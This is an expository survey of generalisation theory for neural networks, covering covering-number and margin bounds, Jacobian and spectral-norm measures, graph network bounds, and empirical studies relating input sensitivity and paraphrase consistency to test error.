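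Training undermines this guarantee because it chooses the weights to fit the training examples. The resulting network could be right on all of these examples and wrong everywhere between them. Stability limits such errors, because if the loss is low at a training example and changes slowly, it must also be low nearby.

Xu and Mannor (2010) turn this idea into a theorem in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells before looking at the data. A training procedure is (K, ε)-robust if the trained model's loss on any training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same cell. Unlike algorithmic stability, this property doesn't involve retraining on altered data.

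### The covering argument

Let n be the number of training examples, of which nᵢ fall in cell i. Let pᵢ be the probability that a new example falls in cell i, and M the largest possible loss. The proof compares two weighted averages:

1. The training error is the average of the cells' mean training losses, weighted by nᵢ/n. The expected error is the average of their mean losses on new data, weighted by pᵢ.
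2. If the two sets of weights were equal, the errors would differ by at most ε, because the two mean losses differ by at most ε in every cell that holds a training example.
3. The weights differ by chance, which adds at most M · Σ|nᵢ/n − pᵢ|. This also accounts for new examples in cells with no training example, where the loss can be anything up to M.
4. The sum in step 3 is twice the largest excess of the training share over the true share for any group of cells. There are 2^K groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given group has an excess of λ/2 is at most e^(−nλ²/2), so the chance that the sum reaches λ is at most 2^K · e^(−nλ²/2).
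5. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives the theorem.

With probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected error − training error| ≤ ε + M · √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

For example, suppose the inputs are points in the unit square and each input has only one correct label, so the loss depends only on the point. Suppose also that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, with distance measured by the larger of the two coordinate changes. If we divide the square into 100 cells of side 0.1, ε is 0.10. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is √((138.6 + 6.0)/10,000) = 0.12, so the gap is at most 0.22. If we use Euclidean distance instead, ε is the diagonal of a cell, 0.14, and the bound is 0.26.

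The cell size involves a trade-off. Cells of side 0.2 raise the total from 0.22 to 0.26, because the loss can vary more within each one. Cells of side 0.05 raise it to 0.29, because there are four times as many cells to sample. A less stable loss makes the trade-off worse. With a Lipschitz constant of 10 instead of 1, the best choice is about 29 cells per side, and the bound is 0.69.

The number of dimensions matters even more. A ten-dimensional cube contains 10¹⁰ cells of side 0.1.

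| Inputs | Lipschitz constant | Cells | Variation within cells | Sampling term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Square | 10 | 841 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Ten-dimensional cube | 1 | 10¹⁰ | 0.10 | 1,177 | 1,177 |
| Ten-dimensional cube | 1 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Since the loss never exceeds 1, a bound of 1,177 is useless, and 0.88 is little better. Bringing the bound back down to 0.22 in ten dimensions would take about a trillion examples. The bound is this loose partly because of the proof. In the ten-dimensional cube, a new point is typically only a little over 0.2 from the nearest of 10,000 random training points, so a 1-Lipschitz loss can differ by no more than that between the two.

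*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) improves the sampling term by using where the training examples fall. The dependence on K drops from √K to log K, according to *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*. The improvement helps if many examples share a few cells, but not if nearly every example has its own cell. As noted in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), the role of ε stays the same, so the improvement doesn't help with a network whose loss varies a lot within each cell.

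### Margins

A classifier's prediction changes only at its decision boundary, so the covering argument works well for its error rate. The margin of a training example is its distance from that boundary. If every training example has a margin greater than γ, we can use cells of diameter γ and split each one by the correct label. Every input in the same cell as a training example then gets the same prediction and has the same correct label, so ε is 0.

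Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, apply this to deep networks. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover the inputs is the covering number N(r). With C classes, and leaving out the small term for δ, the gap is at most

√( 2 ln 2 · C · N(γ/2) / n )

If the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, N(r) grows in proportion to 1/r^k, regardless of how many pixels each image has. Halving the margin then multiplies the bound by 2^(k/2), which is 2 for k = 2 and 32 for k = 10. The theorem requires the cells to be chosen in advance, but the margin is known only after training. Xu and Mannor correct for this with a larger logarithm, which would raise the sampling term in the first row of the table from 0.12 to 0.13.

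The margin also distinguishes real learning from memorising. Sokolić and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of network could fit both real and random labels. A bound that depends only on the number of weights must be the same in both cases, but a margin bound can differ because random labels rule out large margins. Once the training set is large enough for two examples with different labels to fall within γ of each other, no network can label both correctly with a margin greater than γ.

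### From the margin to the Jacobian

Finding the margin exactly is hard, so Sokolić and colleagues derive a lower bound from the network's sensitivity. Let s be the difference between the two highest scores at a correctly labelled training example, divided by √2. This is the distance from the output to the nearest point where the two labels tie. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor of J, the input has to move at least s/J to produce a tie.

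The paper's definition of s uses √2 where it should use 1/√2, so the guaranteed margin is twice as large as it should be. For example, the linear network f(x) = (x, −x) has its decision boundary at x = 0, so the true margin at x = 1 is 1, but the formula gives 2. Correcting this changes a constant but does not affect the argument.

They give four values for J, each at least as large as the one before:

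- the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within the margin of the training example, which measures local sensitivity
- the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere in the region spanned by the inputs
- the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, which treats every layer as if it received its input in the direction it stretches most
- the product of their Frobenius norms, which also treats the rows of each matrix as if they all pointed the same way

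The product of the layers' spectral norms and the product of their Frobenius norms are easy to compute, but both can greatly overestimate how much a network amplifies input changes. For example, multiplying by ten orthogonal matrices of size 100 by 100 leaves all lengths unchanged. The product of their spectral norms is 1, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰.

Even the local value can be pessimistic. The function from the first section is 0 up to 0.50, rises to 1 at 0.51 and then stays flat. If the predicted label changes where the output crosses 0.5, an input of 0.2 is 0.305 from the boundary. The neighbourhood used for the local value reaches the boundary, where the slope is 100, so the formula guarantees a distance of only 0.5/100 = 0.005. The average slope along the path from the input to the boundary would give the exact distance.

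### Spectral-norm bounds

Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, cover the set of functions the network can compute with weights of limited size, rather than the input space, so the number of cells no longer grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They define the margin as the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, rather than as a distance between inputs. Their bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by this margin, and with a second factor that reflects how many directions each layer stretches strongly.

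A later bound for graph convolutional networks has a similar form. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, take it as their starting point. Without an attack, and up to a constant and a smaller logarithmic term, the expected error exceeds the share of training graphs with a margin below γ by at most

√( B² · l² · h · ln(lh) · Φ / (γ² n) ), with Φ = Π‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖²

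Here l is the number of layers, h is the width, and B is the maximum length of a node's feature vector. The product in Φ is the square of the largest factor by which the layers could stretch a signal. Each ratio in the sum lies between 1 and h, and is large when a layer stretches many directions about equally.

For three orthogonal weight matrices of size 64 by 64, Φ is 192. If B and γ are 1, this term drops below 1 only with more than about 580,000 training graphs, ignoring the constant. Doubling every weight makes Φ 64 times as large, but with ReLU it also makes the margins 8 times as large. The bound stays the same because it depends on sensitivity relative to the margin.

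Liang and colleagues let an attacker move each node's features by a limited distance and change the edges in any way, because the normalised adjacency matrix never lengthens a signal. They bound the gap between new graphs and training graphs in error under attack, and the bound's leading factor has the number of classes in place of the width h. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how close the bound is to a measured gap.

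### Covering the space of graphs

The covering argument also works for graphs, given a distance under which the networks are Lipschitz. If the network and loss together have Lipschitz constant C, the loss varies by at most ε = 2Cr within a ball of radius r. These balls can serve as the cells, and two classes need at most 2N(r) of them, where N(r) is the number of balls needed to cover the space of graphs. The difficulty is finding a distance that also keeps N(r) finite.

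For graph neural networks in which each node sums its neighbours' messages, no distance can both make the networks Lipschitz and let finitely many balls cover all graphs, unless the number of neighbours per node is limited. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* proves this with complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other. One layer of unnormalised sums can compute a node's degree, which is its number of neighbours. If the degree is Lipschitz, each ball can contain only nodes with similar degrees. But the degrees in complete graphs grow without limit, so finitely many balls can't cover them all. The Tree Mover's Distance therefore does not by itself give a bound for all graphs.

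Dividing each sum by the number of nodes removes this obstacle. Ron Levie proved a bound for graphs of every size and from any source, under the conditions that make such networks Lipschitz in the cut distance. He estimates the covering number at radius r as 2^(k²), where k is slightly more than 2^(2/r²). At a radius of 0.5, which is coarse for a distance that never exceeds 1 between graphs without features, this formula gives more than 2^65,000 balls. The bound shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(log log n) as the training set size n grows, so it is too loose to be useful for any real training set. For the DIDM mover's distance, Rauchwerger and colleagues proved that the covering number is finite but did not calculate it.

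More useful numbers require stronger assumptions. The survey describes two kinds:

- *All graphs have the same number of nodes.* Graphs that message passing cannot distinguish share a cell. If there are m distinguishable groups, balls of radius 4 cover them with m/2 cells and balls of radius 8 with m/3, in a distance where changing one edge counts for at most 2. There are about 12 million different graphs on ten nodes, so m can still be very large, but for some restricted families the count falls exponentially with the radius.
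- *Every graph is a random sample from one of Γ templates.* A large sample closely resembles its template, so the templates take over the role of the cells. The bound on the average squared gap starts with 2^Γ · M² · π/n. For n = 10,000 and M = 1, this term alone allows a typical gap of 0.04 with two templates and 0.57 with ten. A second term shrinks as the graphs get larger.

According to the survey, the bounds for graphs of a fixed size came close to the measured test error on several datasets, but the template model may not describe real data well if there are only a few templates.

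### Nodes and links in the same graph

Predictions about nodes violate an assumption of the theorem, because two people in the same social network are not independent examples. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, assume only that nodes from different graphs are independent. If no graph supplies more than D training nodes, it is possible to sort the nodes into D groups with at most one node from each graph. The nodes within each group are then independent. The sampling term becomes

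M · √( D · (2(K + 1) ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

With 100 cells and 10,000 nodes (100 from each of 100 graphs), this is 1.21 instead of 0.12. The nodes count for no more than 100 independent examples. The same formula holds for links, and the degrees must again be bounded to keep K finite.

A second theorem covers the common case of a single graph in which some nodes have known labels and the rest are the test set. It also requires algorithmic stability, and K now appears outside the square root as well as inside it. With 100 cells, 10,000 labelled nodes and 10,000 unlabelled nodes, the sampling term is 24. Bringing it below 1 would take almost 6 million nodes of each kind.

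Vasileiou and colleagues also tested whether dependence matters in practice. In two artificial datasets, they trained a graph network on 120,000 nodes taken from either about 1,000 or about 10,000 graphs.

| Dataset | Training graphs | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | 1,003 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| PATTERN | 11,200 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| CLUSTER | 1,017 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| CLUSTER | 9,600 | 1.57 | 1.51 |

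In both datasets, the gap between training and test loss was much smaller with more graphs, as the theorem suggests, though the experiment did not compare the gap with the bound. On CLUSTER, however, the gap disappeared mainly because the training loss rose to more than six times its value with fewer graphs, while the test loss fell by much less.

### A small gap is not a small error

The covering argument bounds only the gap between training and test loss, and it gives a constant function a tighter bound than any useful network. Suppose a classifier gives every input the same label and the two classes are equally common. Every example of a class has the same loss, so two cells are enough, one per class, with ε = 0. For 10,000 examples, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.03, even though the classifier mislabels half of all inputs.

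Stability therefore helps only when the training error is also low, and these two goals can conflict. If the correct answer changes sharply between nearby inputs, a very stable network can't fit the training data. The theorem also concerns the stability of the loss, not of the output. A network whose output changes sharply exactly where the correct answer does can have zero loss everywhere.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* bounds the error itself by assuming that the target function, which gives the correct answers, is stable too. Suppose every possible input is within distance r of a training example, the target function has Lipschitz constant A, and the network has Lipschitz constant B. Moving from a new input to the nearest training example changes the network's output by at most Br and the correct answer by at most Ar. The error at the new input is therefore at most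 (A + B)r plus the error at the training example.

In the unit square, 100 training points at the centres of the cells put every input within 0.05 of a training point, measured by the larger coordinate change. If A and B are both 1 and the error at each training point is at most 0.01, the error is at most 0.11 at every input, not just on average. This guarantee needs a hundredth as many examples as the earlier calculation, but it requires deliberately placed examples, labels without noise, and knowledge of how stable the target is. The average training loss must also be at most 0.0001 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at each of the 100 points. In ten dimensions, the same spacing again requires 10¹⁰ examples.

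The approach suits algorithms because their correct outputs are available for any input. The same work proves that T + 1 small training graphs are enough for a network to learn to find the shortest paths of at most T steps from a marked starting node. The network must have T layers that take minima over neighbours, and its regularised loss must be close to the lowest possible value. The guarantee then holds for graphs of any size, although some edge weights in the training graphs grow exponentially with T. In experiments with two- and three-layer networks, the test error on one family of random graphs was 0.0035 for 64 nodes and 0.0030 for 1,024 nodes.

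### Networks with batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature according to its values across a batch of inputs. Sokolić and colleagues argued that their theory helps explain why such networks generalise well. Batch normalisation in effect gives the rows of each weight matrix a fixed length. Adding layers therefore increases the product of the matrices' Frobenius norms, but the Jacobian can stay small.

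Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network with normalisation can also grow exponentially with depth. For any depth, there are weight matrices of spectral norm 1 for which the constant is at least a fixed multiple of e^(γm), where m is the number of layers and γ is here a positive constant. This can happen even when the weight matrices are orthogonal, and so don't stretch their inputs, and when the network has no nonlinearity other than the normalisation.

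A batch of two inputs with two features shows how this happens. The values of each feature form a column of length 1. Each layer rotates the features by 30 degrees, which mixes the two columns, and then rescales each column to length 1. If the columns start equal, they stay equal through every layer. If there is a very small angle between them, each layer doubles it, because the rotation produces one column of length about 1.37 and another of about 0.37, and stretching the short one back to length 1 magnifies its deviation. After 20 layers, a batch with equal columns and a batch with slightly different columns can be more than 700,000 times as far apart as they were at the start, yet the product of the spectral norms is still 1.

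The product of the weights' norms fails as a bound here because it leaves out the rescaling. With the rescaling included, each layer has a spectral norm of 2.73, so the product grows exponentially with depth and still doesn't guarantee stability. The problem also occurs when comparing single inputs rather than whole batches. At test time, networks normally rescale with stored factors instead of computing them from the current batch. If the factors come from the batch of equal columns, each layer in this example multiplies a single input by a fixed matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2, so some differences between inputs still double at every layer.

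The effect can also change a prediction. Soleymani and colleagues add a final linear layer and find an input whose predicted class scores well above the others, yet an exponentially small perturbation changes the label. So the true margin can be tiny, not just the lower bound on it.

The theorem does not show that training produces such weights. In a test with two features per layer, Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights to make the effect as strong as possible. The ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth for the pair of inputs they constructed, but for random pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th percentile of the ratio barely changed with depth.

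### Which measures survive?

The result undermines guarantees for normalised networks that rely on a global Lipschitz constant or on the norms of the weight matrices alone. Soleymani and colleagues conclude that assuming a moderate Lipschitz constant may be unrealistic for these networks. Counting the cells differently doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce ε.

Measures of stability near the data fit the covering argument better, because step 2 requires less than Xu and Mannor's definition does. The loss can vary a lot around a few training examples, since each exception adds at most M/n to the bound. If 2% of the examples are unstable, a bound for a loss between 0 and 1 rises by at most 0.02. Within a cell, only the average loss on new data has to be close to the training loss. A rare input with a very different loss hardly affects this average, even if it makes the Lipschitz constant enormous.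 However, the training examples alone are not enough to calculate the average.

A local measure of stability must still cover a region of definite size. Suppose the correct label in the unit square is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right. A good network outputs 0 on the left and 1 on the right, with a steep rise between them. Its average slope over the square is 1 however steep the rise, because a steeper rise occupies a narrower strip. Another network outputs 1 within 0.000001 of each training example from the right half and 0 everywhere else. With 5,000 such examples, its average slope is only about 0.04, yet it gets almost half of all new inputs wrong despite labeling every training example correctly.

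The margin shows that the second network is unstable, since half of its training examples are only a millionth away from a different prediction. Yet its average Jacobian norm is lower than the first network's, so a low average norm cannot guarantee a small gap unless something about training prevents such solutions.

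## Do networks that are less sensitive to input changes make fewer errors on new data?

Trained networks with a lower average Jacobian norm may tend to have lower error on new data, although a low norm does not guarantee low error by itself. To test for this link, researchers have trained many networks and compared each one's sensitivity to input changes with its error on new data. Most of these studies use images.

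### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The networks had random settings, with 2 to 65 layers, 1 to 65,536 units per layer, and different nonlinearities, training algorithms and initial weights.

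The main analysis includes only networks that labelled every training image correctly, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks met this requirement. When the training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error. The restriction also excludes networks that are stable only because they give every photograph the same output.

Among the remaining networks, those with larger Jacobian norms had larger gaps on all four image datasets in the study. The number of weights was a poor predictor of performance on new images. The network that did best on them had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training set.

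Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. Four changes reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm:

- correct training labels instead of random ones
- data augmentation, here random shifts and mirror images of the training photographs
- ReLU instead of a nonlinearity that flattens out at 0 and 1
- training on small batches of images instead of all 50,000 at once

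The random-label results show that a network needs a steep function to memorise arbitrary answers, but no network could have predicted such labels for new images. The augmented networks were rarely trained on the original photographs, so few of them reached 100% training accuracy, and the researchers dropped that requirement for this comparison. Lower training accuracy can by itself shrink the gap between training and test accuracy, but the augmented networks also had higher test accuracy than their counterparts trained without augmentation.

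Novak and colleagues warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small change to its pixels, but a small difference in today's air pressure can mean different weather next week. An accurate forecasting network may therefore have to be sensitive to such differences.

### Confidence affects the Jacobian norm

The Jacobian norm in this study measures changes in class probabilities. A network first computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If p is the probability of the correct class, and the raw scores are about equally sensitive everywhere, the gradient of p is roughly proportional to

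p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, is largest when p is 0.5. It is about 0.001 when p is either 0.999 or 0.001, so a confidently wrong network looks as stable as a confidently right one. Novak and colleagues found this pattern in individual test images. The images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

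Confidence can also change the Jacobian norm without changing any predicted class. Suppose a two-class network gives an image raw scores that differ by 2, so the favoured class has a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all the network's scores by 5 raises this probability to 0.99995 and reduces the Jacobian norm at this image by a factor of about 460. The favoured class stays the same for every image, so the error rate doesn't change.

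The Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities, so part of the correlation may come from confidence. Among networks that fit all their training images, one with low confidence on many test images probably gets more of them wrong, and low confidence also raises the norm of the probability Jacobian. Comparing this norm with average confidence as a predictor of test performance would help separate the effect of sensitivity from that of confidence.

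### Smooth deformations compared with random noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared two changes of the same size. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that neither tears nor folds the image. They generated random deformations that move pixels by about one pixel, and random noise η with the same Euclidean norm as the typical change τx − x that a deformation τ makes to an image x. The relative stability of a network f is

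R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ is the median over test images and random changes. A small R means that the network responds much less to deformations than to noise.

Before training, R was close to 1 for every architecture they examined. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern image networks, but raised it for a simple fully connected network. They then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, from fully connected networks to EfficientNets, a family of efficient image classifiers. The test error was approximately

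error ≈ 0.2 · √R

This gives an error of 20% when R is 1 and 2% when R is 0.01. The correlation between the logarithms of the error and R was 0.97.

The table gives this correlation for R and its two parts across five datasets. A positive number means more sensitive networks made more errors. Each part is the squared change in output divided by the typical squared difference between the outputs for two test images.

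| Dataset | Sensitivity to deformations | Sensitivity to noise | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The figure of 0.97 is the best case, because the ratio is a much better predictor than plain sensitivity to deformations only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. The ratio is only slightly better on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and it is worse on SVHN.

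On all five datasets, the more accurate networks were more sensitive to noise. This is why the denominator matters. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, spread equally in all directions around the origin, and the correct label depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive. A network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = h(a·x₁ + b·x₂)

where h rises through 0, steeply or gently, and the sign of f gives the predicted label. A small step s along the irrelevant coordinate x₂ changes the output by b · s times the slope of h. In a random direction, the squared change is on average (a² + b²) · s²/2 times the squared slope. The slope cancels in the ratio, so R = 2b²/(a² + b²), if we use averages instead of medians.

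If a and b are both 1, R is 1 and the decision boundary is 45 degrees from the correct one, so the network mislabels 25% of inputs. If a is 10 and b is 1, R is 0.02, the boundary is off by 5.7 degrees, and the error is 3.2%. Making h steeper raises the sensitivity to both kinds of change but does not move the boundary, so the error stays the same. In this example, the ratio determines the error, not the sensitivity to irrelevant changes alone.

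For small R, the error in the example is about 0.23 · √R. With many irrelevant coordinates, the error would still be proportional to √R, but the factor would be 0.32, so its closeness to 0.2 here is a coincidence.

Petrini and colleagues suggest that good networks build steep gradients near the decision boundary. Two training points on opposite sides of the boundary may be far apart in irrelevant directions. A network that ignores those directions still has to change its output over the short distance between the points in the relevant directions. Their measurements fit this account. With more training images, sensitivity to noise always rose, while sensitivity to deformations rose or fell depending on the architecture and dataset.

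This result contrasts with that of Novak and colleagues, who found that networks more sensitive to small random changes had larger errors. The earlier study used only fully connected networks, measured changes in probabilities and did not divide these changes by the typical difference between outputs. Petrini and colleagues compared mostly convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference reverses the correlation, but together they show that less noise-sensitive networks are not always more accurate.

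### A competition to predict the generalisation gap

A correlation across many networks can come from the settings used to build and train them. If deeper networks have both lower Jacobian norms and smaller generalization gaps, the norm will appear to predict the gap even if it can't predict which of two networks of the same depth has the smaller gap.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, designed a contest that reduces this problem. Entrants submitted a program that received a trained image network and its training data, but no test data, and returned a number meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The contest used 550 networks in eight tasks, each with one dataset and one type of network. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

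The score is the conditional mutual information between which of two networks the program ranks higher and which has the larger gap. The organisers calculated it within groups of networks with the same depth, learning rate or other settings, so a program that only detected depth would gain nothing among networks of equal depth. Scores run from 0 to 100. A program that ordered 76% of pairs correctly in every group would score about 21.

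Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) used stability directly in the runner-up, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They altered training images by flipping them, changing their colours or reducing them to outlines. If the predicted class stayed the same, the penalty was the change in its probability. If the class changed, the penalty was a fixed value, from 1 for extra brightness to 12 for a flip combined with stronger colours. They chose these fixed values by experiment. The method scored 41.8 on the public tasks but only 10.6 on the hidden ones, possibly because the penalties fitted the public networks too closely.

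Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, measured accuracy at a range of perturbation strengths instead of just one. They blended each training image with another of the same class, raising the second image's share from 0 to 50%, and plotted the network's accuracy against that share. Their Gi-score compares the accumulated accuracy along this curve with that of a network that never makes a mistake. A network with a constant accuracy of 80% scores 0.2. Accuracy lost at low shares counts more than accuracy lost near 50%.

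The table compares the competition scores of several measures. The competition winner multiplied the error on half-and-half blends by a measure of how well the network's internal representations separate the classes.

| Measure | Lowest task | Highest task | Average of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on half-and-half blends | 0.03 | 35.30 | 17.48 |
| Gi-score | 0.84 | 42.44 | 21.41 |
| Competition winner | 0.00 | 43.99 | 21.43 |
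| Gi-score combined with blend accuracy | 0.04 | 40.06 | 23.62 |

The full curve was more informative than its end point, and the combined measure beat the winner. But Schiff and colleagues tested eight versions of their scores, with averages from 7.40 to 21.41, and the table shows the best. All four measures were nearly useless on one task, which used CIFAR-10 and the VGG architecture. A half-and-half blend is also a large change to an image. The researchers tried random noise too, but it predicted the gap less well.

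In a second experiment, they trained their own networks with no, partial or full augmentation, using rotations, shifts or colour changes, and tested them on images altered in the same way. The Gi-score was the best predictor in 14 of 16 comparisons. For one type of network on rotated CIFAR-10 images, it scored 41.5, compared with 28.0 for accuracy on randomly rotated training images. However, these scores control for depth, batch size and learning rate but not for the amount of augmentation, which affects both the networks' stability and their test errors.

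The direction of the change also matters in the competition data. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) found that the distance from a training image to the nearest decision boundary did not predict generalisation on most tasks. The distance was a much better predictor when they searched for the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. The nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary. For example, an attack on a handwritten digit can change border pixels that are black in every training image.

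*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) measured how the sensitivity of several image networks is spread over input directions. Barlow Twins responded about equally to many directions, while CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE were sensitive mainly to a few. Networks with such different patterns can have the same Frobenius norm, so the norm alone does not show how sensitivity varies between directions.

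Some successful predictors of performance on new data do not measure stability. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) used image generators to produce artificial test images and measured each network's accuracy on them. On tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, this method beat the competition's top three entries by a wide margin.

### Effective invariance on shifted data

The competition's test images came from the same source as its training images. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, also studied distribution shift. They tested 150 image classifiers on the standard ImageNet validation photographs and on seven other sets, including sketches, blurred photographs and artistic renderings.

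Their measure, effective invariance, compares a network's predictions for an image and a transformed copy. If p and p′ are the probabilities of the predicted classes, the score is

- √(p · p′) if both predictions are the same class
- 0 if they are different

The transformations were rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the removal of colour. For rotations, the correlation between average score and accuracy was above 0.91 on the main test sets, with accuracy on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For colour removal, it was above 0.84. A separate test with 90 CIFAR-10 networks gave correlations above 0.90 for rotations.

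The main baseline was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. On the ordinary validation set, networks with less divergence were more accurate, and the correlation of −0.86 was nearly as strong as the 0.93 for effective invariance. On three shifted sets, the correlation for divergence was between −0.30 and 0.13, while the correlation for effective invariance stayed above 0.90. Networks are often unsure about difficult images and spread their probabilities over many classes, so two such lists can differ very little even when the predicted class changes.

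Effective invariance also correlated with accuracy when Deng and colleagues held the network fixed and varied the test set. The correlations were above 0.90 for six networks tested on many kinds and strengths of image corruption. Measuring effective invariance could therefore help estimate how much accuracy a network has lost on new data without labelling any of it. The correlations do not show that instability causes errors, since heavier corruption can make predictions both less accurate and less stable.

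### Why accurate networks are often stable anyway

Some agreement between a network's predictions on original and transformed images follows from accuracy alone. If a network labels 90% of the original images and 90% of the transformed images correctly, it must give the same label to both versions of at least 80% of them. At 50% accuracy on each version, that minimum falls to 0%. Any study that counts matching predictions will therefore find some correlation between agreement and accuracy when its most accurate networks are also accurate on the transformed images.

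Effective invariance also depends on the network's confidence. If a network's two predictions agree, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.85. If they agree with probabilities of 0.3 each, the score is only 0.3, although the prediction is no less stable. A network with built-in exact rotation invariance would always give matching predictions, so its rotation score would be its average confidence. Deng and colleagues note that such networks may not follow the trend they report.

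They also tested confidence and agreement separately. Average confidence, measured without transformed images, correlated clearly with accuracy on the ordinary validation set but less strongly on the shifted sets. On the shifted sets, agreement alone predicted accuracy less well than the combined score, so both parts contribute.

Training data can be a common cause of stability and accuracy. Fifty of the 150 classifiers were trained on larger or additional image collections, and these tended to be both more accurate and more invariant. Large collections contain objects at many angles and in many colours, so networks trained on them learn to be stable, but they also learn more about the objects themselves. Among networks with the same architecture, 14 ResNet-50s trained with various kinds of augmentation followed the overall trend on two test sets but departed from it on ImageNet-A, a set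 of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had mislabelled. Three ResNet-50s trained on more data followed the trend on all three sets.

### Language models and reworded questions

Recent work on language models found the same correlation among larger models but the opposite among smaller ones. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. They recorded each model's accuracy and its consistency, the share of questions for which it chose the same answer in all six versions. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller models.

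The weakest models may explain the negative correlation. Four of them had the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, to two decimal places, and averaged 24% on questions with four options, as we would expect if each model always picked the same option number. A model that does this is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. Novak and colleagues excluded the equivalent image networks by requiring perfect training accuracy.

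The positive correlation of 0.79 may also partly reflect differences between benchmarks. Each data point is one model on one benchmark, and the larger group has fewer than ten models. An easy benchmark can raise both accuracy and consistency for all of them.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the free-form answers of 13 models from 2025 or earlier on four benchmarks, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. Automatic checks removed paraphrases that altered the meaning, and human annotators agreed with 92–98% of the results. In the table, a conflict means that a model's answers to different wordings of the same question received at least two different grades, such as correct and incorrect. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SimpleQA of short factual questions.

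| Model | GSM8K correct | GSM8K conflicts | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 62.7% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 83.1% | 31.7% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.8% | 23.1% | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 93.2% | 20.8% | 3.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 94.6% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 94.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
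| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 15.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |

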